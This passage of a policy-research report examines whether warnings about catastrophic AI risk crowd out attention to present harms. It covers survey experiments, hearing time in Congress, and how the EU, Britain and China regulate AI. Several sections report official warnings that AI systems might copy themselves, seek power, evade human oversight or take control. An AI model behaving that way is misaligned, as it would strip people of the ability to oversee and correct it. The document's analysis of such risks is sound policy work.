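| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms were increases, though only one was statistically significant. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

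The exception is in the second study, where people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Distraction would produce a fall like this, because a lost job may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The third study did not reproduce the fall. A simple average of the two results is about −0.15 points, so any real effect of this kind is probably small.

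Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. This is strange, since an existential catastrophe would include most of the immediate harms and much more. Participants may have used the top of the scale for anything serious. If so, the impact ratings would be a poor way to detect changes in priority.

Rating scales have a similar weakness, because a participant can give every risk a nine. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published test of distraction on the ratings. They measured responses to five headlines rather than to months of news coverage. The immediate harms they discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the results provide little evidence about data centres, military use or competition with China.

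In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Worry and attention

Psychologists call the idea that one fear displaces another the "finite pool of worry". Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested it using the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. They measured worry through self-reports, and attention through self-reports, tweets and news coverage. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but people did not worry less about climate change. The Psychologist reported a similar result from a British study of about 124 million tweets, which found fewer tweets about climate change but little sign that concern had fallen.

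Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, but critics of extinction talk mostly complain that it takes attention away from other AI risks. Attention seems to be more limited than worry. A senator could worry just as much about chatbots and children after a briefing on rogue AI and still have less time to work on the issue.

The pandemic is an imperfect comparison, because it changed nearly everyone's daily life and had little to do with climate change. AI risks all involve the same technology, so a hearing called because of a hacking incident can easily turn to deepfakes, and a reporter assigned to AI may cover both.

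### What is scarce in a legislature

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that every public institution has a limited carrying capacity for social problems. Problems compete for limited space in newspapers and limited hearing time in committees. The theory supports both the distraction claim and its reverse, but problems compete less when institutions can expand their capacity.

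Congressional hearing time is somewhat flexible. The House Agriculture Committee held 39 full-committee hearings in 2015 and 2016 but only three in 2019 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings*. The count omits subcommittee hearings, so some of the work may have moved there, but a chair who wants more hearings can evidently hold them. Congress can also examine a subject outside committee hearings. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, for example, held briefings and forums that it described as a complement to the committees' work.

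AI hearings are also spread across many congressional committees. More than two dozen have some authority over AI, according to the Federal Bar Association, which counted at least eight that held AI hearings within six months. Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024) reported that in about a week in January 2024, separate panels discussed the use of AI in criminal investigations, at the Library of Congress, at the Department of Veterans Affairs and in Congress's own offices. A discussion of extinction in another committee probably would not have stopped any of these.

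An AI hearing often competes for time with other business in the same committee, not with other AI hearings. EESI (2025), a non-profit that follows environmental policy, counted 25 congressional hearings on climate, energy and the environment in March and April 2025. AI, data centres and electricity use were among the main themes. If the energy committees had dropped the sessions on those themes, they would probably have discussed pipelines or wildlife instead of rogue AI.

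AI concerns are more likely to compete for attention when one committee handles several of them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has the FRONTIER Act and is also responsible for electricity and consumer protection. Its members must choose which bills to mark up (amend and vote on). Floor time is even scarcer, especially with only a few days left before an election. But a bill that passes almost unanimously, as the Ratepayer Protection Act did in the House, probably takes little debate time from other bills.

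Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, drew a similar distinction between individuals and policy when the headline experiments appeared. He said he had already changed his mind about both. He thought advocates of AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were reluctant to work together.

### A fixed total and a growing one

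Suppose House committees spend 40 hours on AI in the six months before a serious incident, four of them on catastrophic risk. Suppose also that catastrophic risk takes up 30% of AI time in the six months after the incident. The table shows the result if total AI time stays the same and if it grows by half.

| Hearing hours | Before | After, fixed total | After, growing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 4 | 12 | 18 |
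| Other AI concerns | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| All AI | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The share of time spent on other AI concerns falls from 90% to 70% in both cases, but the hours spent on them fall by eight if the total is fixed and rise by six if it grows. A study that reported only shares would find crowding out in both cases.

Hours alone can also mislead. If other AI concerns would have reached 50 hours without the incident, perhaps because several states had just passed chatbot laws, then 42 hours is a loss of eight. Committees also have to find the 20 extra hours somewhere. If they took them from veterans' health care, that subject lost time, even though AI risks did not crowd each other out.

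### How to test both claims

No published study appears to measure how Congress divides its AI time among different risks. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) comes closest. It used software to sort testimony from 28 hearings by topic, and found that lawmakers began the year talking about deepfakes and a new federal agency for AI and ended it examining specific harms and their remedies. The distraction claim would predict the opposite for the year in which extinction warnings peaked. But Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, many of which prefer narrow rules to a new agency, and the analysis does not show how long lawmakers would have spent on specific harms without those warnings.

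A better study would count the minutes that members and witnesses spent on each risk in every AI hearing and markup over several years. Hearing titles don't reliably show which risks were discussed. The July 2023 Senate hearing called "Principles for Regulation" covered existential risk along with privacy, misinformation and jobs, according to Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Committee names are an even worse guide. *Hearings*, an online tracker that searches titles and committee names for AI, lists a session on packing the Supreme Court because the subcommittee that held it also handles AI.

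Coders would need to be able to assign a minute to more than one risk, since a question about Chinese hackers stealing a dangerous model concerns both competition and catastrophe. The researchers would then compare the minutes before and after a focusing event with the levels predicted by earlier trends, and report total AI time, each risk's share and the time left for other business. The distraction claim would gain support if time on present harms fell below the predicted level only in the committees that took up catastrophic risk.

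The reverse claim, that child safety crowds out catastrophic risk, can be tested with an event that drew attention to child safety, such as the September 2025 Senate testimony by parents who had lost children. If the claim is right, time spent on catastrophic risk should have fallen below its trend in the following months.

The attack on Hugging Face would be a poor first test. It came shortly before a recess and an election, and control of Congress changes in January 2027. EESI notes that a new administration or new leaders in either chamber can change the number and subjects of hearings. Researchers would do better to combine several events from different years, though there have been few large ones.

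Staff time would be the hardest part to measure, because Congress publishes no record of how aides spend their days. If an aide spends three days on amendments to the FRONTIER Act instead of a chatbot bill, hearing transcripts wouldn't show it. Researchers could ask a sample of aides to keep diaries for two weeks every few months.

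## How the European Union, Britain and China rank AI risks

Midterm elections, the Senate's 60-vote rule and rivalry between congressional committees all affect what Congress does about AI. The European Union, Britain and China have none of these, but they face AI systems with much the same abilities. If the technology determined how governments rank AI risks, their rankings should be similar. Large differences would suggest that institutions matter more. This section measures each government's priorities by its official statements, the binding duties it imposes, and the money or staff it commits.

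### Binding duties in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has the strictest law of the three on catastrophic risk. Its AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

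The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that the Act's rules address, including loss of control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disasters. A law already in force therefore covers loss of control, though the list does not rank it above manipulation or violations of rights.

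The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

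Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code lets each developer propose how much risk is acceptable, a weakness it shares with SB 53, but the Commission can reject the proposal. After four months, it is too early to tell whether it will.

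The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. The EU delayed this protection against discrimination by 16 months but began enforcing duties on loss of control on schedule.

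This does not necessarily show that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms. The original timetable already put the rules on general-purpose models first, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The two sets of rules also affect different companies. Only a handful of developers, mostly American, build models with systemic risk, while thousands of European businesses use high-risk systems and can complain to their own governments about the cost.

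The EU's order of priorities is different when measured by funding. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. It relies partly on a panel of 60 independent experts for scientific advice on enforcement, and the panel first met only this summer. As in the United States, such a gap is weak evidence of priorities because infrastructure costs so much.

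### Expert testers without a regulator in Britain

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying the institute's work "won't change".

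Britain was still interested in loss of control after it renamed the institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not ignore these risks. Under the change, the institute left bias to others and added a team on criminal misuse. Some of its staff now work on child safety, so its headcount no longer reflects concern about catastrophe alone.

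Measured by government spending, catastrophic risk ranks high in Britain. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to a London speech by Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Kanishka Narayan is the AI minister and has a seat at the cabinet table. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over four years, that is about $40 million a year, four times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, from a country with a fifth of America's population. The same budget included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports £60 million for a fund that supports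 British AI companies.

Catastrophic risk ranks much lower in British law. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. No British law requires developers to let the AI Security Institute test a model before release, and no official has a specific power to halt a model. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

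The institute relies on voluntary access to models, which good staff and ample funding can't guarantee, and its testing has already been interrupted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models, and the institute had only recently resumed its tests when Narayan spoke in October.

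The British government added a clause on AI to a cyber security bill that was already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as a broad power to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece from a company that monitors AI agents, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. According to Miller, the minister could not immediately give an MP an example of such an incident. The government plans to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, so either reading could prove right.

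The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made some of the strongest statements on loss of control by any head of government. On 30 November 2026 he told MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control, disclosing risks, allowing independent checks and keeping the technology from bad actors. In a letter to him the day before, the institute warned that AI could outpace human oversight but said it was highly uncertain whether systems would ever build better versions of themselves without people, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

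Burnham was therefore asking other countries to agree to checks that British law did not yet require. A country that hosts few frontier developers has good reason to want an international agreement, though the request could also be hypocritical. When Narayan listed in his speech what he had already done, he named a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and an announced social media ban for under-16s. His remarks on frontier models were mostly about future plans.

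### China's warnings about control and rules about content

Chinese officials have described loss of control in plainer language than most American ones. In October 2023 China's foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called on developers to keep AI under human control at all times. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warned that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. A revised version a year later gave loss of control more space and also covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

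Both versions are guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly govern what chatbots say. Companies offering generative AI to the public must keep out content that threatens state power or "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A model could meet these requirements and still be able to escape its developer's control.

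On 15 July 2026 China added rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft proposed that companies remind users they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when someone talks about suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children. American states have passed similar laws on companion chatbots, though the Chinese regulator also polices political content in these services.

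Most of China's publicly reported AI spending goes to industrial policy. In May 2024 China set up its third state-backed chip fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. There seems to be no public figure for government spending on testing models for dangerous abilities. Several Chinese research bodies formed a network in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British institute, but the network divides up work that its members' staff already do.

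China also encourages its developers to publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The British committee notes that such models are hard to control once released. A government that ranked loss of control as the top AI risk would probably restrict these releases, at least for the most capable models. China may consider current models too weak to be dangerous, or it may value the customers and influence that free models bring.

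### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The EU, Britain and China have also signed joint statements on AI. In November 2023, they and 26 other countries endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent. It also called bias, privacy and other everyday concerns "critically important".

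At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further by agreeing to work out when an AI risk becomes "severe". Such risks could include a model finding ways to evade human oversight. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

The Paris statement of February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) put wider access to AI first among its priorities, which also included jobs, the environment and AI's energy use. The February 2026 *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) covers skills, science, access and growth, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

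| Declaration | Uses of "risk" or "risks" | Wording closest to catastrophic risk | Signatories | US | Britain | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | More than 15 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 1 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | 60 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | "potential security aspects" | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

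The only risk named in the Paris statement is to "information integrity". The United States and Britain declined to sign it, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. A British spokesman said the statement did too little on national security and gave too little practical detail on global governance.

The language changed partly because different countries signed. The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and many of the new signatories have no frontier developers, so they have more reason to ask for access to AI than for rules on training it. The host also chooses the theme, and Britain, France and India called their meetings the AI Safety, AI Action and AI Impact summits. But 27 of the 29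 original Bletchley signatories, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention catastrophe.

Endorsing the New Delhi declaration did not oblige the EU or Britain to do less about catastrophic risk. Less than six months later, the EU began enforcing its duties on loss of control. Britain, which endorsed the same text, was giving its testers more money by October. The declarations are better evidence of what a large group of countries will agree on than of what any one of them is doing, since they made catastrophic risk appear to be disappearing from Europe's agenda in the year the law on it came into effect.

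### Regulators, companies and elections

The three governments differ most in what they have made compulsory.

| Concern | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Binding duties on developers | Voluntary testing, a clause in a pending bill | Voluntary framework |
| Child safety | Ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, from December 2026 | Social media ban for under-16s announced | Rules on human-like chatbots |
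| Data centres | Draft law with sustainability targets | Pending bill extends cyber security rules to them | National programme to build them in western provinces |
| Military use | Outside the AI Act | Defence policy | Defence policy |
| International competition | Same draft law aims to reduce dependence on a few suppliers | Fund for British AI companies | Chip fund, AI Plus plan |

The EU's draft Cloud and AI Development Act (described in techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*) treats data centres mainly as something Europe needs more of, whereas American voters have mostly been trying to limit them.

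Much of the table reflects the laws and regulators that were already in place or in progress. The EU had decades of experience with product safety law, and the AI Act began in 2021 as one such law. Legislators added duties on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, so catastrophic risk did not need its own law. China's internet regulator already controlled online content and could extend its rules to chatbots. Britain used a cyber security bill that it was already passing. The AI Act excludes military use because EU members control their own defence, so the exclusion does not reflect how dangerous military AI is.

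The influence of domestic AI companies is harder to interpret. A government with few frontier developers has less to lose by regulating them, and the EU fits this pattern. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral, but the binding duties survived. Britain has even fewer independent developers and has no such law. Smith argues that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models and cites research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A frontier AI law can't have caused Britain's delays, because Britain had none, but fear of longer delays could still discourage ministers from passing one.

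China has many frontier developers and regulates them heavily, though mostly on content, so the presence of powerful companies doesn't prevent regulation in general. It may still discourage rules that would slow the development of better models, which China and the United States both consider essential to competing with each other.

Election calendars explain less than the American case suggests. Britain has not passed a frontier AI law, even though Labour has had a large majority since 2024 and does not have to hold a general election until 2029. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, three months before its elections. China has no competitive national elections but regulates companion chatbots much as several American states do. Campaigning parents may speed up child-safety laws in a democracy, but such rules evidently can be passed without them. The Chinese government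 may also be worried about public anger, or may want another way to supervise what people read.

New AI incidents and capabilities may explain when leaders start to talk about catastrophic risk, while institutions may explain whether a law follows. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that British ministers were exploring new powers over dangerous AI systems by September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Burnham's warning followed a cyberattack on a government department that he suspected AI tools had enabled. AI capabilities had changed a great deal in those months, while British institutions had changed little.

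Three governments are too few to establish that an existing regulator, strong domestic companies and an approaching election explain how governments rank AI risks. These three yes-or-no factors make eight possible combinations, and four governments, counting the American one, can cover at most half of them. The cases are also not independent, because governments read each other's laws, sign the same declarations and negotiate with the same companies, and American pressure may affect what Britain does. The European Union, Britain and China also differ in wealth, legal tradition and relations with Washington, any of which could matter more than the three factors.

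Researchers would learn more by following one government while a single condition changes. Britain may soon provide such a case. If ministers create the regulator that the Commons committee wants, while the companies, the parliamentary majority and the election date stay the same, researchers could see whether binding duties on frontier models follow.
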